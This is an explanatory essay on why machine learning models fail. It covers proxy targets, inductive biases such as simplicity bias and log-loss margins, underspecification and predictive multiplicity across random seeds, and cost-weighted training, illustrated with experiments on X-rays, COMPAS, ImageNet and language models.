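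Defenders of prediction can reply that every measurable target is a proxy. Wang and colleagues largely accept this, and Passi and Barocas call such translations "always imperfect and partial". Even the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, and patients with less access to care may have more of them. Whether a mismatch is a reason to reject a model therefore depends on how large it is, whom it harms and what the decision-maker would do without the model.

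The alternative is often unaided human judgment, which Wang and colleagues agree can be inconsistent, costly and biased. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a meta-analysis covering 56 years of these comparisons. A model that predicts outcomes can also do better than the experts it replaces, for instance by finding signs of disease that doctors miss, whereas a model trained to copy doctors would learn to miss them too. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. As other alternatives, they point to simple formulas that people can work out by hand, and to lotteries among qualified applicants where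 nobody can predict success well.

There is strong evidence that the choice of target can decide whom a model harms, but the case for presuming all predictive decisions illegitimate is much weaker. The view also explains some failures better than others. Developers of the X-ray networks chose the right target, pneumonia, and a network still learned to detect the metal token. The view can explain this only if failing to rule out the token counts as asking for the wrong thing, and if every such omission counts, the view no longer excludes any other cause.

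## The view that the learner prefers the wrong patterns

Every X-ray that showed the metal token also showed the lungs, so a network's reliance on the token may have come partly from the learner's own architecture, loss function or *optimizer* (learning algorithm). On this view, when several patterns fit the data equally well, the learner settles on one for reasons that may have nothing to do with what its developers want.

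The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalize. Gordon and desJardins later broadened his definition of inductive bias. In the task with three yes-or-no features, four rules fit the data, and on each unseen input two of them give one answer and two give the other. A learner that treats the four rules alike therefore has no basis for choosing between the answers.

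Mitchell's argument shows only that learners need a bias. It takes experiments to find out whether the biases of actual learners suit the tasks people set them, and many of the best-known experiments use images.

### Texture instead of shape

The preference of convolutional networks for texture over shape is a well-known example. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured it with pictures in which the two conflict. They gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. People generally judge such pictures by shape. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, gave the cat picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. Its next two guesses were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

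The researchers then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures, and the network learned to rely on shape. This supports the data view, because changing the images changed the behaviour. It also means that the architecture could already use shape, and the original photographs contained plenty of shapes. But texture may have been the better predictor in those photographs, in which case the data would explain the network's reliance on it.

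### Networks that used half of each image

A cleaner test needs two patterns that predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah and colleagues, reports a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes a version in which a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. A model can predict the label from either half of the image or use both, which could help if one half later becomes unreliable.

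Harshay Shah and colleagues trained four well-known convolutional networks on such images, then randomized one half of each test image at a time. The AUC stayed at a perfect 1.0 when they randomized the photographs, but fell to chance when they randomized the digits, even though the photographs were still enough to identify the label. The result held for three different pairings of digits and objects. Since both halves predicted the label equally well in the training data, the reliance on digits must have come from the learner. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence than the elephant-skinned cat.

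The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn simple patterns and neglect complex ones when the simple ones are enough. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar experiment with all ten digits and all ten kinds of object, in which a network again relied mainly on the digits. The results also suggested that training can erase some of the random features a network starts with, which would make it harder to learn anything from the photographs later. However, when Yunis constrained gradient descent over successive rounds of training, networks from the later rounds extracted substantially more information from the photographs.

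Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, can easily become a circular explanation if "simple" comes to mean whatever networks learn first. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists many competing definitions of a "simple" pattern. Harshay Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in the boundary between classes, while other researchers use the size of the smallest model that can learn the pattern.

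Paren avoids this by constructing patterns whose difficulty is known in advance. Each pattern is a *parity*, meaning the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only some of the hidden bits doesn't help, so longer strings make harder patterns. Paren trained two architectures on these patterns. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, did better than multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, when some of the labels were wrong. But transformers had trouble with long strings even with plenty of data, while the perceptrons kept improving on them as the data grew. Architecture may therefore affect which patterns are easy for a learner. The comparison is loose, though, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and Paren trained the two with different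 settings.

### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

Simplicity does not account for every failure of this kind. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, produced one in a linear model, where the shortcut was no simpler than the stable feature and was a worse predictor. Each example in their simulation has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and 300 input numbers:

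- The first number is the shortcut. It equals 10y in about 90% of the training examples and −10y in the rest.
- The second number is the stable feature, which always equals y.
- The other 298 numbers are noise, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The model predicts +1 if its weighted total of these numbers is positive. A model with a positive weight on the second number and zero weight on the others would make no mistakes. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 examples with *log-loss*, the usual loss function for classification. They then tested it on 1,000 new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

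The model classified every training example correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, which is worse than flipping a coin. Accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data. The training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹, so the optimizer had evidently not got stuck. The model was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% accurate where it gave the wrong one.

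On an ordinary held-out test, where the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy would have been about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. Developers who knew that a perfect score was possible would have realized that something was wrong, but others might well have been satisfied.

The explanation that Puli and colleagues give depends on *margins*. The margin of an example is its label multiplied by the model's total, so it is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the model is more confident. For a margin m, the log-loss is

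log(1 + e^(−m))

This loss gets smaller as m grows but never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger, so they keep growing. Earlier mathematical work had proved that, under gradient descent, the proportions between the weights approach those of the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

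Relying on the shortcut adds less to the sum of squared weights than relying on the stable feature. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, which adds 1² = 1 to the sum. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin wherever the shortcut is right, and adds only 0.1² = 0.01. Wherever the shortcut is wrong, however, this weight gives a margin of −1, and the model's other weights have to raise it to 1.

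The model can use noise to fit training examples where the shortcut is wrong. Suppose there is just one such example. Its 298 noise numbers are unique to it, and their squares add up to about 298. If the weight on each noise input is 2/298 times the number in that example, multiplied by the label, the noise adds about 2 to the example's margin and brings it up to +1. The squares of these weights add up to only about 4/298, or 0.013. The noise weights also shift all the other margins a little, randomly up or down. Making up for that takes somewhat larger weights, but the model's squared weights still total less than 0.1. If the model got even half of each margin from the stable feature, that total would be at least 0.5² = 0.25.

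A new example has new noise, so the noise patterns the model memorized are useless and it relies on the shortcut. In the simulation, the shortcut was wrong in about 100 training examples. That many noise patterns are harder to tell apart, but the model still fit all the examples.

### What the theorem assumes

Puli and colleagues proved that this must happen under certain conditions. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number in which the shortcut is wrong, d the number of inputs and B the factor that scales up the shortcut, which was 10 in the simulation. The theorem requires n to be large enough, and it also requires

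k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ × k × log(3n) and B > C₂ × √(d/k)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin model depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. On new examples where the shortcut is wrong, such a model does no better than a coin flip. The conditions say that exceptions to the shortcut must be rare and that there must be enough noise to memorize them. The shortcut must also be large enough to be cheap.

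With the constants used in the proof, the theorem requires d to be in the tens of millions even if k is 1, so it does not cover the simulation. The simulation is better evidence about models of ordinary size, but its result depends on the settings. When Puli and colleagues used 200 inputs instead of 300, the model still put some weight on the shortcut but got every test example right.

The scale of the shortcut also matters. Puli and colleagues made it ten times as large to mimic earlier findings that networks typically learn shortcuts first. Developers often rescale their inputs so that all have the same spread, which here would remove the advantage the shortcut gets from its larger scale. Rescaling would help less with photographs, because no single input number represents the background.

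Other changes to the learner did not solve the problem. A neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each, also got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. *Weight decay*, a common remedy for memorized noise, penalizes large weights, but in a linear model with 800 inputs its best setting raised test accuracy only to about 50%. Stronger penalties made accuracy worse than no penalty, probably because the shortcut needs smaller weights than the stable feature does.

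### Why equal margins would avoid the shortcut

A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong. Puli and colleagues therefore considered a model that must give every training example the same margin. If the model used the shortcut, the shortcut would add to the margin in most examples and subtract from it in the others, and the noise would have to cancel the difference exactly in all 1,000. This is impossible with only 298 noise weights, because there are far more equations than unknowns. The weight on the shortcut must therefore be zero. The noise weights must be zero for the same reason, so the model uses only the stable feature.

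The proof requires more training examples than inputs. Large neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so they can give every example the same margin in many ways, some of which may use the shortcut.

Developers can push a learner towards equal margins by choosing a loss that rises again when a margin becomes too large. One such loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ × f(x)²

where f(x) is the model's total and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this loss, a linear model trained on the same kind of data, again with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, reached 100% test accuracy. Only the loss had changed, so this is strong evidence that log-loss was one cause of the failure. Losses of this type also raised worst-group accuracy on three standard benchmarks.

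The title *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* is still too strong. Dataset shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on, and the simulation included a drastic shift. If the shortcut had been unrelated to the label in training, relying on it would hardly have lowered the loss. The failure required both a misleading correlation in the training data and a learner that exploited it.

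LeCun proposed showing the learner equal numbers of examples from each category. One way to balance the groups is to give rarer examples more weight in the average loss, but Puli and colleagues point out that, under the theory, this leads to the same maximum-margin model as before. Discarding examples until the groups are the same size can produce a different model, which may depend less on the shortcut, but it leaves less data to learn from.

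### Whether the optimizer matters

Enni and Assent hold that the learning algorithm implies no behaviour of its own because the best model is the same however one finds it. They allow that two algorithms can produce models that perform differently, since often neither is guaranteed to find the best one. But their argument depends on the objective having a single best model. When many models fit the training data perfectly, how the optimizer searches can determine which one the developers get.

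Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. In the simplified networks that they could analyse mathematically, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and moves on to weaker ones later. Muon evens out the speeds. It takes the change that gradient descent would make to a layer's weights, which is a matrix G, and splits it into separate directions of different sizes:

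G = U S Vᵀ

The matrix S holds the sizes, and U and V hold the directions. Muon drops S and changes the weights by a multiple of UVᵀ, so every direction gets a step of the same size and the network learns strong and weak patterns at the same time.

To see whether this affects what a network relies on, the researchers lit up one extra pixel in each image of a handwritten digit. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could use either one to predict the label. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimizer on the same images, then tested both networks on images where the pixel belonged to a different digit. The network trained with gradient descent predicted the label that matched the digit more often than the one that matched the pixel, and the network trained with Muon did the opposite. When training ran for 100 passes instead of ten, the gradient-descent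 network's accuracy on these conflicting images levelled off, so its reliance on the digit was probably not temporary.

Dragutinović and colleagues then varied the brightness of the pixel and measured the best accuracy that each network reached on images without it. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. The researchers attribute this to the order in which the networks learn the two patterns. Gradient descent concentrates on the stronger pattern, which is the digit when the pixel is dim and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both together, so it relies on the pixel more than gradient descent does when the pixel is dim, and less when it is bright.

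The choice of optimizer also affected how well a model handled a new task. The researchers trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with gradient descent could then count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2. The transformer trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2.

Enni and Assent's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule. It is still partly right, because neither optimizer inherently favours digits or pixels, and the data also affects which one the network relies on. The experiments were also small enough to run in minutes on one graphics card. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Muon at larger scale, and that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with plain gradient descent. The experiments do not test whether an optimizer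 can change which social groups bear a model's errors. That would require data about people.

### What more data can change

If a learner's preferences were fixed, more data of the same kind would make no difference to which pattern it used. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data matters a great deal. They treat learning as compression, as though the learner were looking for the shortest way to write down all the training labels. Leaving out a part that is the same for every model, the length in bits is

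L + N × D

where L is the length of the model's own description, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits that each label needs because the model's predictions are imperfect. A simple model has a small L and an accurate one has a small D.

Suppose that a model based on background colour has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while a model based on an animal's shape has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. The colour model has the shorter total for fewer than 2,250 examples, and the shape model does above that. A third model, with L = 10,000 and D = 0, might also identify where each photograph was taken and use the peculiarities of each place. It would have the shortest total above 90,000 examples, but it might fail on photographs from new places.

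Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as low or high. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour also predicted the label, and the networks switched from colour to shape as the training data grew. In another, each source of images had its own collection of watermarks, which were hard to learn but predicted the label very well. These networks used shape first and later switched to the watermarks. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

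The researchers estimated L from how much data a network needed to learn each feature on its own. They did not infer simplicity from the choice they were trying to predict, so the theory is not circular. It is still an idealization, because real networks switched gradually from one feature to another, and real photographs rarely contain features that are so easy to separate.

These results support much of the data view. Enough data will overcome a preference for a simple shortcut if the stable feature predicts the label better. More varied data should make this happen sooner, because it makes the shortcut less accurate. But collecting more of the same data can also lead the learner to adopt complex cues that fail elsewhere. And more data makes no difference if two patterns both predict the label perfectly, because D is zero for both and the simpler one gives the shorter total however large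 N is. By this reasoning, adding more images that paired a 0 with a car would not have made the networks use the car.

More data can also slow training. When Paren limited training to 10,000 steps, transformers were sometimes less accurate with more distinct examples, because they were slower to fit them. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data.

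The view that the learner prefers the wrong patterns has the most support for spurious correlations, though much of that evidence comes from artificial data. The view does not explain why the health program passed over Black patients, because a learner with an ideal inductive bias would still have predicted cost. It also cannot easily explain why the same learner, trained on the same data, produces different models.

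## The view that training leaves the outcome to chance

Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and, often, how images are cropped or flipped. A number called the *random seed* fixes all these choices, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such arbitrary choices can determine how a model behaves in use, and that a held-out test may not reveal the difference.

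### Many models with the same score

Let F be the family of functions that the learner searches, and let R(f) be the average loss of a function f on new examples from the same source as the training data. The set of near-equivalent models is

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

where R_min is the lowest loss that any function in F can reach and ε is a small tolerance. The learner is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. That does no harm as long as they all behave alike wherever people use them.

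Suppose an X-ray model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is +1 if the lungs look cloudy and −1 if they look clear. The second, x₂, is +1 if the metal token is where one hospital puts it and −1 if it is where another hospital puts it. In the training data, both inputs are +1 for every pneumonia patient and −1 for every healthy one. The model computes ax₁ + bx₂ and predicts pneumonia if the total is positive. Any weights a and b that add up to 1 give a total of +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy, so a model that uses only the lungs and a model that uses only the token both classify every training patient correctly.

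Gradient descent on the squared error changes a and b by equal amounts at every step, because the two inputs are always equal. The difference between the weights therefore never changes from its random starting value. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, training ends at 0.6 and 0.4. If a different seed starts a at 0.1 and b at 0.3, and nothing else changes, training ends at 0.4 and 0.6. For a patient with cloudy lungs at the other hospital, x₁ is +1 and x₂ is −1, so the total is a − b. That total is 0.2 for the first model, which detects the pneumonia, and −0.2 for the second, which misses it.

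D'Amour and colleagues show the same problem in a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Modelers can estimate only this difference from the early data. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But about 30% of the population would be infectious at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

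### How this differs from a fault in the data

D'Amour and colleagues call it a structural failure when a model scores better on the data by using the wrong pattern. One of their examples is the surgical ink in photographs of moles. In the example of the lungs and the token, by contrast, the model the developers want is among the best-scoring ones, but the data don't distinguish it from the others.

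Retraining can test the two explanations. If the data were the only cause, copies of a model trained on the same data with different seeds should all fail in the same way. If underspecification is also a cause, copies with nearly equal held-out scores should differ on a *stress test*, which checks a particular behaviour that matters in use. Comparing copies also helps show whether a failure is due to chance or to a consistent tendency of the learner. When Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that paired digits with photographs, the networks relied on the digits every time, so chance explains little of that result.

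A defender of the data view could answer that a few X-rays of cloudy lungs with the token in the other place would have determined which feature the model learned. That is true, so the disagreement is partly about words. But developers could also determine this without new data by cropping out the token, and their model would still score perfectly on the held-out test. In contrast, removing the ink would probably make a network less accurate on the inked photographs.

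### What happened when researchers changed only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger set of images, varying only the random choices in its final stage of training. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

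| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among copies of ResNet-50 was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

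However, all 50 copies did badly on pixelated images. Their average accuracy fell by 56 points, with a standard deviation between them of only 2.4 points. Chance affected how badly each network failed, but something they shared, in the data or the learner, made them all fail. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed reaches only a small part of F*, so their method underestimates underspecification. They are right, but this does not show how much of the shared drop underspecification would explain.

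The medical imaging results are similar but weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Two copies that were similarly calibrated on the four familiar types of camera were calibrated quite differently on the new one. The researchers also tested ten copies of a network for skin conditions on four skin types. The variation was hard to explain by sampling noise for only one of the darker types (p = 0.03), and one such result in four is weak evidence.

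The language experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from scratch five times, then trained each version further on each task 20 separate times, which produced 100 models per task. On one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the standard test. They differed more in how closely their tendency to link "she" or "he" to an occupation followed the actual share of women in that occupation, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences were, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The more accurate models relied on gender only slightly more than the others, which suggests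 that the stereotype was not necessary for accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used five seeds for each of three architectures, and all the networks did about equally well on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The recorded times and tests partly reflect hospital routine, such as when staff draw blood, and that routine may differ elsewhere. On the altered records, the networks did worse and their scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in seed each changed many decisions, mostly at different points in the patients' records.

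The problem affects linear models as well as neural networks. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, so a model that predicts a trait from a person's genes can use any one variant from a cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that used different variants from each cluster. The models performed about equally well on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their performance varied far more on other people, and a model's performance on one population was only weakly correlated with its performance on the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

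### Opposite decisions about the same person

Equally accurate models can also make different predictions about individuals from the population they were trained on. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity* and illustrate it with 100 data points. The points could represent people with or without each of two features, 25 for each combination, who reoffend if they have exactly one of the features. Four linear models tie for the best accuracy, 75%, and each is wrong about a different 25 people. Any two of them therefore make different predictions about 50 people, and the prediction for each of the 100 people depends on which of the four models is used.

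How much two models can disagree depends on how accurate they are. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot be larger than their error rates added together. If the best model has an error rate of R and another is at most ε worse, then

share of conflicting predictions ≤ 2R + ε

Two models that are 99% accurate can disagree about at most 2% of people. Models that predict reoffending are less accurate, so they can disagree about many more. On data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored, the best linear model that Marx and colleagues could find was wrong in about a third of cases. Another model, at most one percentage point less accurate, made different predictions for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best model. In a related dataset on violent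 crime, that share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

Marx and colleagues searched for the models that disagreed most, so these figures describe what could happen rather than what usually does. When they instead trained 1,100 linear models using a standard program with various settings, the 17% fell to 7% and the 44% to 10%.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured disagreement without looking for extreme cases. They trained 101 random forests on random resamples of the COMPAS data and calculated each person's *self-consistency*, the probability that two of the models agree about that person. If B₀ of the B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", it equals

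1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. About half of the people scored below 0.7, so for each of them at least about 18 of every 100 models went against the majority. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so any one model's prediction for them was close to a coin flip. The disagreement came from which examples the learner happened to receive, not just from the seed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes such variance from multiplicity, which concerns only models good enough for developers to deploy.

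Comparing models only by their yes-or-no predictions can miss differences in the risks they estimate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. That difference could matter to a lender that sets interest rates by risk.

### Seeds in language models

For language models, the effect of the seed seems to depend partly on size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to the next word. The models' predictions grew apart early in training, and only the larger models' predictions came closer together again. The models agreed less on rare words, and on words that carry content, than on common words such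 as "the". This suggests that scale reduces the seed's effect, although two models could agree closely on the average word and still differ on a stress test.

Researchers have had few repeated training runs to study. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs, using nine new seeds for each of five model sizes, and found that some runs were outliers. Their largest models have 410 million parameters, far fewer than leading language models.

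Varying only the last stage of training, known as *fine-tuning*, in which developers adapt an existing model to a task, takes less computation than repeating all of training. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models on tables of data such as credit records. Models that performed equally well made conflicting predictions about the same input, sometimes even when a model gave its prediction a high probability. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise reports that individual predictions can be inconsistent even when overall accuracy is stable.

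Even a single trained language model can make arbitrary decisions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how a fixed model's decisions vary with randomness in generating an answer, the order of the options and rewording that preserves the meaning. Training cannot cause this variation, since nobody retrains the model, but the person affected might not care whether the arbitrariness comes from training.

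### When the variation is too small to matter

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that seeds matter little. Jordan trained the same small image network 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test, but this was mostly luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Developers who retrain such a network until its test score improves therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images.

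The result concerns average accuracy, but individual predictions still varied a great deal. One image got the right label from 36.2% of the networks. The result also held less well for unfamiliar data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 points for sketches, which is larger but still modest.

Jordan also found an exception in the large version of BERT, whose accuracy after fine-tuning varied about ten times as much as the smaller version's. D'Amour and colleagues used the large version, so their language results may overstate how much other models vary. Unstable training probably doesn't explain all the variation they found, though, because their models had very similar scores on the standard tests.

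Arbitrary scores may also matter less if people make the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21).

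This experiment is well designed, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be as large as about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The officers also read the whole application and used no cut-off score. When software decides alone, any disagreement between models directly affects the people being assessed.

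### Averaging models and settling their disagreements

Combining many models makes predictions more stable but not necessarily correct. In the example of the lungs and the token, averaging over many seeds would give both inputs a weight of about 0.5. When the two conflict, the total would be close to zero, so the averaged model would not clearly favour either answer. D'Amour and colleagues warn that if some members of F* fail in new settings, averaging them all may do worse than carefully choosing one.

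Cooper and colleagues also point out that if models split evenly over a person, the majority vote of a new batch could easily go the other way. They therefore let the combined model abstain when self-consistency is below a threshold, such as 0.75. On a standard dataset for predicting income, single random forests had an error rate of about 17%. The combined model's error rate was 8% on the people it made predictions for, and would have been close to 40% on the rest. On the COMPAS data, however, abstaining would have left almost half the cases for someone else to decide.

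*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) offers a more ambitious solution, which uses disagreements between models to find and correct their errors. Suppose one model gives a group of defendants a 30% risk of reoffending and another gives them 60%. If 55% of similar defendants in the data reoffended, the first model is 25 points too low for that group, and raising its predictions makes it more accurate. If this is repeated, the two models must eventually agree about almost everyone. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets. It never took more than seven rounds and nearly always eliminated substantial disagreement.

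Some arbitrariness remains, because the result for a larger collection of models depends on the order in which developers reconcile them. The procedure also needs data on which the models disagree, so it would not help in the example of the lungs and the token, where all the models give the same answers on every X-ray from the original hospitals.

### Adding requirements

D'Amour and colleagues prefer to narrow F* by specifying more of what the model should do. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how long people stay infectious from studies of patients, rather than from early case counts alone. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on the standard test as one trained with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models by constraining the set during training instead of explaining one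 arbitrary member afterwards.

A requirement helps only if it concerns the behaviour that the data left open. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie between their COMPAS models by picking the one whose accuracy differed least between African Americans and everyone else, but 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on that measure. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research by Long and colleagues in which group fairness requirements made predictions about individuals more arbitrary. Marx and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people receive conflicting predictions, as they do test error, and consider giving those people the more favourable prediction.

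## Does writing the cost of errors into the objective reduce errors?

Putting developers' real priorities into the loss function can make a model's predictions worse. Engineers often give missed cases of pneumonia more weight than false alarms, because a missed case can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm is usually only an inconvenience. In the tests reported in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), networks made better predictions when the researchers left this weighting out of training and applied it afterwards, even when the weighted loss itself was the measure of success.

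### Two ways to use the same costs

Suppose doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can either use *weighted training*, which multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by 99, or train the model in the ordinary way and adjust its probabilities afterwards.

To find the right adjustment, one can work out what a network should output if its loss is weighted. Log-loss charges −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Let q be the chance of pneumonia, given what the network has learned from the image, and let w be the weight on pneumonia. If the network outputs a probability of p, its expected loss is

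−w × q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, the best output is q. With w = 99, a 10% chance of pneumonia becomes 9.9/(9.9 + 0.9), or about 92%, and a 50% chance becomes 49.5/50, or 99%. A 1% chance becomes exactly 50%. A system that flags every image with an adjusted probability above 50% therefore flags everyone with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia, which is the threshold that follows from the doctors' costs. With more than two possible labels, developers multiply each label's probability by its weight and divide by the sum of these products.

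Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. They trained a convolutional network to choose among the labels. One disease at a time received 99 times the weight of any other label. They also fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and put the extra weight on the hardest category in each. They ran each method five times to separate its effect from chance, and the table gives the averages. The decision score counts each correct classification by the weight of its label. A higher score and a lower loss are better.

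| Label with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weighted training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (cloudy patches) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
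| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighting in every case. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 27.3% for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted runs, so the choice of random seeds is unlikely to explain the difference.

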